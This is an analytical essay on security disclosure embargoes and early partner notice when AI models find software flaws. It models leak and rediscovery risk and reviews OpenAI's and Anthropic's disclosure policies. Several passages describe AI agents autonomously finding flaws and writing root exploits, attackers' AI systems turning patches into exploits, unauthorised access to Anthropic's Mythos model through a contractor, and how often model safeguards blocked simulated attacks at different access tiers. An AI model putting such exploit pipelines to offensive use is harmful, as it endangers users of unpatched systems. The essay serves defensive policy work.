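The rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher in the first version of the study. Some of Chrome's "duplicates" were actually entries generated by Google's automatic testing system, or several reports from one person. The same mistake is easy to make with the duplicate counts from 2026.

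The two studies have different results partly because they cover different flaws. Exploit developers keep flaws that they expect to stay secret, while the flaws in Herr and colleagues' data had been reported for repair and were probably easier to find on average. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told nobody.

RAND's estimate works out to about 0.02% a day, so a flaw under a 60-day embargo would have had roughly a 1% chance of rediscovery. The Chrome figures imply at least 0.2% a day during the first month, and the Android figures nearly 0.5%. In slides that accompany Herr's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, RAND's Lillian Ablon suggested that the low rates may mean either that flaws are hard to find or that there are so many that two people rarely find the same one. If the second explanation is right, fixing one flaw protects users only modestly,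 because an attacker can find another.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

An OpenAI experiment in October 2026 is the best available evidence of how crowded the search for flaws has become, though it is harder to interpret than it first appears. Its subject was the Linux kernel, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the system, which ran on a model the company had not yet released. The work went through several stages:

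1. One group of AI agents selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user's program can reach, about 7% of the code.
2. A second group read those parts and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each bug in an isolated virtual machine, and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. Exploit-writing agents produced 1,169 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These came from 948 distinct flaws.
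5. The system wrote a patch for each flaw, and security researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before sending anything to the maintainers.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, developers had patched 61 flaws of this kind in the original project and were preparing patches for another 43. People were publicly reporting and discussing 299 more.

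News outlets disagree about what these three numbers count. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* treats the 61 patched flaws as part of OpenAI's 948. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the 104 patched or nearly patched flaws as other bugs, which other contributors fixed while the scan was running.

If TechRadar is right, other people had fixed or were fixing 11% of OpenAI's findings within ten days, or about 1.2% a day. Adding the 299 flaws under public discussion raises the share to 43%, or about 5.5% a day. Both rates are far above the 2017 estimates, but they may be too high even if TechRadar is right, because some of the patches may have been in progress before the run began and a few may have resulted from OpenAI's own early reports. If Hackaday is right, the numbers show that many people were finding this kind of flaw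 in the kernel at once, but they don't measure how often people found the same ones.

The experiment also shows how much rediscovery depends on the model. TechRadar notes that OpenAI compared the 948 flaws the new model found with 24 exploits from the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the two had similar time and money, someone with only the older model would have missed most of what the newer one found.

The kernel is probably close to the worst case for secrecy, because it is famous and anyone can read its code. A library that only a few hundred companies use may get much less attention from researchers and attackers.

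### Duplicate reports

OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers, provides clearer evidence that different people are finding the same flaws. In *OpenSSH 10.5 released*, Miller (2026) wrote that the team had seen "a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. Miller inferred that attackers, who don't report what they find, could probably discover these bugs too. The team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version.

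The July release notes in Openwall's archive include one such pair, in which a Red Hat employee and an unaffiliated researcher separately reported that the same setting was being ignored. But neither announcement gives the total number of AI-found bugs, so we can't calculate a rate from "a number of cases".

Duplicate counts from the big programmes are easier to misread, though they look more precise. Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 1,654 (23%) are duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This doesn't show how often other people found the same flaws, because many of the findings Anthropic reported duplicated its other findings, according to its dashboard. Akrites's estimate of 30% is better evidence because its reports come from many companies, though one company may report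 the same flaw twice.

American companies' access rules also don't cover every capable model. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI vet every partner, they won't know who is running a model like this on the same code.

### How many flaws attackers find first

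Rediscovery matters most when the second finder is an attacker, and attackers seem to use far fewer secret flaws than the number of duplicates would suggest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) analyses flaws disclosed or exploited from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's analysts saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's flaws.

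Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, an increase of less than 40%. The rise may have accelerated recently, since Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports 22 in August.

A daily rediscovery rate of 1% for ordinary flaws is hard to reconcile with these numbers. At that rate, attackers would learn of 45% of flaws during a 60-day embargo. If only a tenth of the flaws disclosed in August had been through such an embargo, attackers would have known about nearly 500 of them in advance, but Google counted 22 zero-days that month. Some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers ignore many flaws they could use, but the true rate for most flaws is probably still well below 1% a day.

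The rediscovery rate could be much higher for the flaws that most need remediation partners. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google suggests this is largely because researchers point their AI agents at sensitive software. Attackers have good reason to search the same software.

There is some direct evidence of attackers finding new flaws with AI. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, made the informed guess that there were "probably many more" beyond those Google could trace, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

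### From patch to exploit

Attackers can wait for someone else to fix a flaw, then use the patch to work out what it was. Google's analysts attribute most of this year's growth in exploitation to n-days, flaws that are already public. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes them as saying it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to compare versions of a program and read security announcements. In November Google found a server where an attacker was running such a system. Its agents compared code from before and after a patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

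The time between disclosure and attack has fallen accordingly. Attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025, according to Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future (Carrier Management, 2026). Understanding a fix can take even less time. Linus Torvalds recalled that kernel developers used to quietly tell Linux distributions to upgrade, and usually nobody worked out why. In May 2026, someone published a blog post about the implications of one fix within three hours, according to *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*.

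An average like Leslie's can describe only the flaws that attackers bother to exploit. Three examples from 2026 show how widely the time varies:

- An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that lets an attacker run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Google treats attacks on AI-found flaws like this one as an early indicator, not yet an established trend, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.
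- Attackers took about a week to start using a flaw that let them into some OpenSSH servers with any sufficiently long password. As Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains, it mainly affected one small Linux distribution, Alpine.
- The remotely exploitable flaw in the kernel's networking code, which distributors were slow to fix, had seen no mass attacks about three weeks after the original project released its fix. Someone was already scanning for vulnerable servers, though, and at least 2.1 million were reachable in the relevant way.

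When a serious flaw is easy to exploit, a distributor should expect to have about a day after release before attacks begin, and possibly only hours. Attackers never exploit the great majority of flaws, so a rule that treated every flaw as urgent would create many secrets for very little benefit.

### Leaks from Microsoft's early-notice programme

Microsoft has shared details of unfixed flaws with outside security companies since 2008 through its Active Protections Program. Members use the details to prepare detection rules before Microsoft releases its monthly patches. The programme has had one confirmed leak and one well-known suspected leak.

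The confirmed leak happened in March 2012, when Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, code that triggered the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data from the original report in the code. In May, Microsoft announced that it had expelled one member, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

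The code became public after the patch did, which limited the known harm. Attackers saved the time they would have needed to study the patch, but users could already install the fix. Nobody has shown publicly whether attackers had the code earlier.

The suspected leak concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but later traced the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said members of Microsoft's programme were notified on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought someone had leaked the details.

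Microsoft reviewed whether the programme was the source. By August 2025 it had not announced that any member was responsible, and the timing alone doesn't prove that one was. The contest had already made it public that SharePoint had a serious vulnerability, so an attacker could have searched for it. The first patches were also incomplete, and attackers got round them, which explains much of the later damage without any leak.

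Microsoft nevertheless stopped giving proof-of-concept code that month to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. China, for example, requires companies to do so within 48 hours. These members now get a written description when the patch comes out. The change reduces a real risk, since such a member may have to pass on a secret even if all its employees are honest. But it is not evidence that a member leaked the SharePoint flaws.

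### Spectre and Meltdown

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern processors, failed because Linux developers were working on fixes in public. Google researchers had told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies and their partners planned to announce them on 9 January 2018. Around the turn of the year, outsiders noticed large and oddly rushed changes to the Linux kernel and began to guess what they were for. The Register published the outline on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws a day later.

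The repair was visible in public code, so the secret could get out without any partner breaking a promise. Limiting the number of recipients doesn't remove this risk, and in this case it also left out organisations that needed time to prepare. Intel didn't tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, which learned about the flaws from public reports. Several smaller cloud companies had to start work in January while larger competitors were finishing.

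During the Meltdown embargo, teams at the German company Cyberus and at Graz University of Technology in Austria each discovered the flaw independently of Google, years before AI models could do this kind of work. Even difficult flaws can be rediscovered, especially when published research leads several experts to look in the same place. Both teams reported what they found, and there is no good evidence that attackers knew about Meltdown or Spectre before January 2018.

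### The Mythos access case

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people from a private online forum had been using Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission. They had reportedly gained access partly through someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, though the main source for this is the group itself.

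The people involved got access to a model, not a list of unfixed flaws, so this was not a leak from an embargo. It is still relevant because a list of partners doesn't include their contractors. A company that shares a flaw with 100 organisations may also be trusting several hundred suppliers. PHP's embargo, with almost as many vendors, failed partly because the person who posted the news was never told to keep quiet.

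### Putting the two risks together

A simple model shows how the two risks interact. Let *r* be the chance that attackers rediscover a flaw on any given day, *q* the daily chance that any one partner leaks it, and *n* the number of partners. The daily chance that attackers learn of the flaw is then roughly

λ = *r* + *nq*.

The probability that they still don't know after *t* days is e^(−λ*t*). Adding up the probability that they do know over an embargo of *T* days gives the expected number of days on which attackers know about the flaw but users have no fix:

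*T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / λ.

Suppose that attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding the flaw themselves (*r*), that each partner has a 0.01% chance each day of leaking it (*q*), and that the embargo lasts 60 days. These numbers are invented. With 100 partners, the total chance of a leak is also about 1% a day, so attackers are about as likely to learn of the flaw from a partner as from their own search.

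With no partners, attackers know about the flaw for an average of 14.9 days before release. Telling 100 partners on the first day raises the average to 25.1 days, but it falls to 7.4 days if they do enough of the repair work to halve the embargo. Telling them only in the last five days adds less than 0.1 days compared with having no partners, because little time is left for a leak.

Early notice also helps users after release. Suppose that without partners, 10% of users are protected on release day and the rest take 30 days to install the fix, so the average wait is 27 days. If the partners' preparation raises the protected share to 40%, the average wait falls by nine days, to 18. The table combines both effects.

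| Who knows, and when | Days attackers know before release | Average days users wait after release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partners, 60-day embargo | 14.9 | 27 | 41.9 |
| 100 partners from day one, 60-day embargo | 25.1 | 18 | 43.1 |
| 100 partners in the last five days, 60-day embargo | 14.9 | 18 | 32.9 |
| 100 partners from day one, who halve the embargo | 7.4 | 18 | 25.4 |
| One partner from day one, who halves the embargo, and 99 in the last five days | 4.2 | 18 | 22.2 |

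With these numbers, telling everyone at the start is slightly worse than telling nobody, unless it speeds up the repair. The best plan is to tell one firm that can help with the repair at once, and to wait until near the end to tell the firms that only distribute the fix or shield against attacks. In practice, more than one repair firm may be necessary, but each has to save enough time to justify the extra risk of a leak.

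The case for late notice holds even if partners are much less trustworthy than the example assumes. If a partner leaked the details to attackers as soon as it received them, five days before release, attackers would gain only about 2.8 extra days on average, because they would sometimes have rediscovered the flaw themselves. That is less than the nine days saved by preparation. This result depends more on the nine-day saving than on the leak rate, so it depends on partners being able to protect more users on release day.

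Data from the PHP release suggest that some partners can make this much difference. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that did not show a fixed version of PHP on 22 October, the day after the release. On five networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 96% showed a fixed version two days after the release. On four cloud networks where owners install their own updates, 13% did, and the share had risen only to 23% after two weeks.

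If a third of users were on hosts like the first five and the rest ran their own servers, about 40% would have the fix within two days. So the example's 40% is plausible, although the example allows no time for installation. Thirty days looks too short for the other users, which would make good preparation more valuable than the example suggests. But IPinfo chose hosting companies that manage updates well, and its figures don't show whether early notice helped them. A good host might have done nearly as well if it had learned of the flaw on release day.

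### How the result changes with rediscovery

The downside of telling 100 partners on the first day depends heavily on *r*, the least certain number in the model. The following table varies *r* while keeping the 60-day embargo and leak rate the same. The first row roughly matches the rate for Chrome in 2017, and the last row is close to the highest reading of OpenAI's kernel experiment.

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Days attackers know, no partners | Days attackers know, 100 partners from day one | Days added by partners |
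|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.5 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 14.9 | 25.1 | 10.2 |
| 5% | 41.0 | 43.8 | 2.8 |

Leaks do the most damage when a flaw would otherwise have stayed secret for a long time. Including partners adds almost 14 days of exposure in the first row of the table and less than three in the last. If rediscovery is as common as 5% a day, there is little reason to worry about partners, but also little reason for a 60-day embargo, as maintainers who prefer to fix flaws in public argue. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find belongs near the top of the table, so as few people as possible should know about it until other models can find it too.

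### Which assumptions fail

In the model, each partner leaks independently of the others. But partners share chat channels, suppliers and sometimes a government, so one mistake or one law can affect many of them at once. If several partners would leak for the same reason, counting each separately exaggerates the chance of at least one leak, but removing one of them reduces that chance by less than the formula predicts. Partners' leak rates also differ, so a volunteer with an encryption key and a company with thousands of contractors shouldn't have the same *q*.

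The formula also assumes that a leak reaches attackers at once. As far as anyone knows, that did not happen in 2012. Early rumours about Spectre and Meltdown indicated where to look but did not describe an attack, and the first leaked posts about PHP had no technical details. The formula therefore overstates the harm from many leaks, but AI reduces this error because a capable model may need only a hint to find the attack.

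Another assumption is that the release date never changes. Maintainers who notice a leak can publish early, as the companies did with Spectre and Meltdown. The option to publish early further strengthens the case for late notice, because maintainers are likely to have a finished patch if the leak happens near the planned release date, but only a report if it happens in the first week.

The chance of rediscovery also changes over time. In the 2017 data it was highest in the first month, which would give attackers more time than the formula predicts for the same overall rate. It may now jump whenever someone releases a better model, so an embargo that seemed safe may become too risky within days if anyone can run the new model on the same code.

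The totals in the first table also count a day before release the same as a day after it. Before release, perhaps one group knows about the flaw and uses it against a few chosen targets. Afterwards, thousands of people can study the patch and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The days after release are more dangerous for most users, so the totals probably understate the value of preparation. But the days before release may be worse for those a spy agency might attack with a secret flaw, such as a dissident or a defence ministry.

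## How partners could be chosen and held to terms

Telling most partners late limits the damage from a leak, but maintainers still have to decide which organisations to tell, what each may learn, and what to do about one that breaks the agreement. OpenAI proposed a procedure on 21 October 2026, the day PHP released its fix. It is for critical flaws that affect many products at once, and Help Net Security describes five stages:

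1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also set the strongest AI models to look for ways round the patch and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need a head start, such as distributors and security vendors, get one.
3. The people running the response bring in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
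5. After the patch is out, the same people publish guidance and keep helping operators to install it. For PHP, OpenAI released a tool that helps administrators find affected versions, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站*.

Trying to bypass the patch before release is a sensible precaution, since Microsoft's first SharePoint patches were incomplete and attackers bypassed them. The order of the other steps is more debatable. A distributor that hears early has longer to prepare, but may have to redo its work if the fix changes. Governments hear before many distributors do, which gives an agency time to write its warning, but a maintainer who fears that spies would use the flaw may prefer to tell the distributors first.

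OpenAI proposes three criteria for early notice: what an organisation can do to protect people, how long it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment. Each receives only what its job requires, which might be a working exploit or network logs that show signs of an attack. The maintainers have the final say.

In practice, the maintainers' final say will probably work as a veto over a list that someone else draws up, and whoever draws it up will have most of the influence. PHP's maintainers may know which distributors package their fixes promptly, but they can't easily judge whether a hosting company's contractors would keep a secret. A foundation with one full-time employee also can't investigate 100 vendors while it repairs the core of the language.

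OpenAI left open how long the period before disclosure should last, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and how to fix old versions that no longer get security updates. It also asked whether governments or operators that have lost administrative access to systems they own or have authority to manage should use a vulnerability to patch those systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that governments might even have to fix flaws on other people's servers, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026).

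Patching other people's servers raises questions of consent, and it may not work. The researcher Yotam Perkal told TechRadar that most of the public PHP2Shell exploits were unreliable on real systems. The flaws could also crash a website. A government that tried to repair servers this way in October might have missed many of them and taken others offline.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

The labels that limit who sees Akrites's reports come from the Traffic Light Protocol, which British officials devised around 2000. The table draws on explanations by Hackaday and in *Traffic Light Protocol* by Enel CERT, the security team of an Italian energy company.

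| Label | Who may see the information | Example for a software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the people in the original exchange | Named engineers work on the fix and may not tell colleagues |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A distributor's packaging team prepares an update |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A service firm warns the hospitals it works for |
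| GREEN | A trusted community | Security teams in one industry discuss a defence |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The maintainers publish their advisory |

A remediation consultancy with 2,000 affected clients could arguably warn all of them without breaking plain AMBER. An unreleased fix therefore needs AMBER+STRICT or RED, and with RED the sender has to include every engineer who will work on the fix as a recipient.

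The labels have no legal force of their own. Akamai writes that the protocol works because the participants want it to, and the usual penalty for ignoring it is losing other people's trust. Other laws may still apply. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, an Austrian law firm, notes in *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026) that premature disclosure can lead to claims for damages if it is unlawful, culpable and harmful. After a leak like PHP's, in which several people revealed different details within hours, it would be hard to prove who caused the harm.

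A contract can turn the label into a legal duty. According to Tech Brew, members of Project Glasswing signed confidentiality agreements that they had initially requested. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and the consultant who spread the PHP flaws' CVE numbers had no connection to the companies involved.

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. Version 1.0 makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the label on shared information. Anyone who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows has to ask the original source.

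### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic may tell

Both companies publish rules for handling flaws they find in other people's software, but neither set gives distributors or filtering companies a regular role.

Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports vulnerabilities privately and usually waits for the maintainer's consent before publishing. It may also share a finding without consent, either with the public or with bodies that receive, analyse or pass on vulnerability information, such as CISA. That category fits a clearing house better than Debian or Cloudflare. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI sets no fixed deadline because it expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix.

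The policy seems to conflict with the October proposal, in which maintainers decide who learns of a vulnerability early. The two are compatible if OpenAI bypasses maintainers only when they can't be reached or won't act, both of which it lists among its reasons for going public. But the policy also allows for other cases, and it gives nobody a right to rely on it.

Anthropic's new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, sets deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch comes out, if that is sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.

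Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline from 90 days because the old norms assumed that people fix flaws at human speed and that others are unlikely to find the same ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* quotes the company as saying that "neither assumption holds today". Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will also move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

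Shorter deadlines leave less time for partners. If the maintainers take 28 of the 30 days to write a fix, distributors may get only two days to package it. The PHP flaws would have needed an exception, because 30 days plus the extension would have ended on 24 September, almost four weeks before the fix was released. Anthropic allows exceptions for unusually complex repairs. Anthropic also aims to notify "affected parties" before publication when a flaw reflects a pattern across many projects. Distributors could well count, but the policy doesn't define the term.

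Anthropic has different rules for flaws that Glasswing's members find. Members originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms, according to Quartz (2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that they can tell other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers and the press.

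A bank in Glasswing can therefore take a flaw straight to a repair firm. This is quicker than OpenAI's procedure but gives maintainers less control. It also lets members choose who learns of the flaw next, which does little to address critics' existing objection that a few dozen organisations see the findings first.

### Vetting firms and naming people

Vetting is meant to keep out organisations that would leak a secret or couldn't use it. It takes staff time and is usually too slow to start after someone has found a flaw. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access, for example, may take a few weeks. A programme therefore has to approve firms in advance and then choose among them for each flaw, which is how Chainguard plans to use its capability manifests.

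Approval to use a model is a poor basis for sharing vulnerability details with a partner, because the AI company keeps control over the model but not over details it has shared. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, five times each. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts without special access, 46 with Defense Access, and none with Red Team Access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

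Vetting for early notice should therefore cover different questions: how quickly the firm has delivered earlier fixes, which contractors can read its messages, and whether any law requires it to report flaws to a government. The linux-distros list already checks delivery times, and Microsoft has taken reporting laws into account since August 2025.

Naming the individual recipients addresses the problem in the PHP consultant's case, where the news was passed on without its conditions. The linux-distros list names individuals, and so does Akrites when it restricts a report to the assigned team. The main drawback is that a firm can't start work if its only named engineer is ill, so each firm needs at least one deputy.

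The tools could also be better. GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo date, according to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), so someone has to state the date separately and make sure that everyone who joins later sees it.

### Staged notice and withheld exploits

Staged notice gives most partners fewer days in which they could leak. OpenAI's proposal includes it, and Chainguard asks each firm how much lead time it needs. Maintainers do most of the extra work, because they have to send several rounds of messages while still finishing the fix. A partner that underestimates how long its work will take will miss the release, so every firm has a reason to ask for more time than it needs. Comparing the requests with how long the work actually took would help discourage inflated requests.

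Withholding exploits limits how much a leak can reveal. Microsoft withholds them from members in countries with reporting laws, and Anthropic generally plans to wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. But some partners can't test their patches or filters properly without an exploit.

A triage firm that already has the exploit could test a filtering company's rule and report only whether it works. This would add perhaps a day, but only the triage firm would hold the exploit. For a partner that only packages the fix, a harmless test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code may be enough.

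Withholding an exploit protects less than it used to. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and Chainguard found the PHP flaw overnight after a single hint. If a patch leaks, withholding the exploit may delay a well-equipped attacker by only a few hours. It is still worthwhile because many attackers can copy an exploit but can't write one that works.

### A written test for ending an embargo

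After Chainguard published its PHP builds early, people argued about how much evidence of attacks would have justified it. Lorenc called the standard a grey area in a POLITICO interview, which the Romanian newspaper Adevărul summarises in *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. A written test would settle the standard before the embargo begins. It would have to define what counts as evidence, who judges it, and what each partner may then do.

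Parts of such a test already exist. Under OpenAI's proposal, participants would reconsider the release date after an attack, a leak, or a public code change that reveals the flaw, or if a stalled repair raises the risk to users. Anthropic's policy cuts the target to seven days for a flaw under active exploitation, and maintainers who are working on a fix can request seven more. But the policy doesn't define active exploitation.

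The PHP case shows that the definition affects whether and when the test could have been met. If the test had required a confirmed break-in, nobody could have met it before the release. If it had required only a single attempt on a decoy server, the attempt on 17 October would have been enough, but Amazon didn't notice it until four days later. If it had required matching attempts seen by two companies, it might have been met in the early hours of 21 October, when both Amazon's decoys and Cloudflare's network were receiving them, provided the companies had reported them at once.

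Publishing the fix at that hour would still have hurt users whose distributors weren't ready. The test could therefore set a different threshold for each action. Two matching reports might be enough for filtering companies to switch on their rules, while any release of code would need the maintainers' approval. Cloudflare's filters would probably have met this test, but Chainguard's builds would not have.

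A written test also has drawbacks. Someone has to be available at any hour to judge the evidence. If the threshold is low, anyone who has heard of the flaw could trigger an early release by sending suspicious requests. A vague test would be worse than none, because each company could claim that it had followed the rules.

### Publicity, suspension and public reports

A ban on publicity removes one reason for partners to act early. Hackaday, citing Akamai's essay, recalls that in 2014 a handful of companies with advance notice of Heartbleed advertised that they were already safe while Linux distributors were unprepared. OpenSSL's policy that year banned such publicity. Firms lose some valuable attention under a ban, but not much if it ends when the maintainers publish their advisory.

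Hackaday sums up Akamai's advice as "protect first, publish second". A company would switch on its protection, tell its customers privately, and publish a blog post later. Delaying the blog post is sound advice, but a network with thousands of customers can't tell all of them about a secret flaw and expect it to stay secret. During an embargo, the ban on disclosure has to cover messages to customers as well.

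Suspension gives a programme some way to enforce its other terms. Microsoft expelled a member in 2012, and OpenSSL can drop an organisation that leaks. But much of the harm falls on users. If Debian lost its early notice for six months because one volunteer made a mistake, everyone who runs Debian could get fixes later. A suspended firm may also find the next flaw itself and have little reason to keep it secret.

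The penalty should therefore depend on whether the breach was accidental or deliberate. After an accident, it may be enough to require a prompt report and investigation, as the linux-distros list does. After a deliberate breach, a programme could withhold technical details of the next few flaws from the firm but still supply finished packages on release day. That would punish the firm while doing less harm to its customers.

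Public reports would provide evidence that the debate lacks. The published count of vendors under the PHP embargo, for example, doesn't show how many had protection ready. After each release, a programme could list the organisations included, the date each joined, the kind of information it received and whether it was ready on time. This would take some work and embarrass a few companies. Attackers could also use the list to choose which firms to break into before the next release, so the programme might have to publish only a summary.

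Anthropic's dashboard is a useful start but shows the limits of voluntary reporting. In June 2026, VulnCheck complained that the dashboard had stayed at 27 fixed flaws for almost three weeks, although Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published advisories. Ten other findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws that were already overdue. The extra time may have helped users, but a deadline is less binding if the company that set it can keep extending it.

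### Four candidates

The following example applies OpenAI's criteria to a flaw like PHP2Shell. Anyone can exploit it by sending a web request, many distributors ship the software, and the maintainers have a tested fix two weeks before the planned release. The times are illustrative.

| Candidate | How it can protect people | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux distributor | Backports and packages the fix | The patch, an explanation and a test for the flaw | 7 to 14 days before release |
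| Content-delivery network | Filters traffic to its customers' websites | A description of the attack, with sample requests | 2 to 3 days before release |
| Consultancy with thousands of staff | Installs updates for clients | The public notice, then the finished package | At the same time as everyone else |
| Small firm that runs hospitals' computers | Installs updates and disconnects machines | A request to have staff on duty, then the package | The day before release, then release day |

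The distributor is the easiest case because it needs the time, its record is public, and it can name the few people who will do the work. The criteria are harder to apply if it supports a very old version that takes a month to repair. It then has reason to get earlier notice, but earlier notice raises the risk of a leak. A reasonable compromise is to tell one firm that can write the difficult backport and let the distributors package it later.

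A content-delivery network, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It needs to know what the attack looks like, but OpenAI's criteria don't settle when it may switch on a filter. Fastly thinks providers should act together when the embargo ends, whereas Cloudflare acted on the traffic it was seeing. A written test would settle in advance when a network may act. The network should receive nothing about a flaw like the one in wolfSSL, which a filter can do little to block.

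Whether a large consultancy should get early notice of a vulnerability depends on the team. IBM, for example, owns Red Hat, whose engineers package PHP and need early notice as much as Debian's do. IBM's consultants don't need it to install a finished update. So Red Hat's engineers should get early notice but not share it with the consultants, as the linux-distros rules already require.

This gets harder if a client runs its own modified version of PHP and only the consultancy knows how to repair it. Three of the consultancy's engineers would be doing a distributor's work, but for a single client. Their protective role would be real but very narrow, and the criteria include no minimum number of people a partner has to protect.

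The small hospital firm is the hardest case because the criteria conflict. An attack on a hospital could do great harm, and the firm may need several days to agree with the wards when to restart their systems. Only six people might need to know about the vulnerability, which would help keep it secret. But the firm may have no security specialist, and its remote access to every hospital makes it an attractive target. Someone has to decide whether the possible harm to hospitals justifies including the firm despite its weak security.

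Under equal treatment, hundreds of similar firms would qualify too. Suppose each partner has a 0.01% chance of leaking each day, the invented rate used in the earlier calculations. Telling 500 such firms two days early would carry roughly a 10% chance of a leak, compared with 3% for telling 20 distributors two weeks early. The firms would also have nothing to install until release day. Warning them to have staff available, without naming the software, gives them much of the benefit at far less risk.

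### Does vetting favour large firms?

Critics can fairly object that vetting favours large companies. A corporation has staff to fill in forms, get security certificates and answer messages at night, while a firm of six people may lack such staff yet keep secrets better. The AI companies have tried to avoid this problem when giving access to their models. OpenAI wants to include "legitimate actors of all sizes", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026), and individuals can verify their identity online. But early notice of vulnerabilities needs stricter checks, so it can't be as widely available.

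The best reply is that small operators can get protection through their providers without learning about the vulnerability before it is made public. The hospital firm can install a distributor's package on release day and put the hospitals' public websites behind a filter prepared in advance. Within two days of the PHP release, nearly all the websites in IPinfo's sample whose hosting companies updated PHP for them had a fixed version.

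This reply doesn't cover everyone. People on shared hosting had to wait for their provider to install the PHP fix, as the consultant Daniel Card told ITPro. A filter at the edge of the internet doesn't protect a machine that staff reach only from inside the hospital. To make the arrangement fairer, a programme could require any distributor or network that gets early notice to protect all its users at the same time, including those who pay nothing, as Cloudflare did with PHP.

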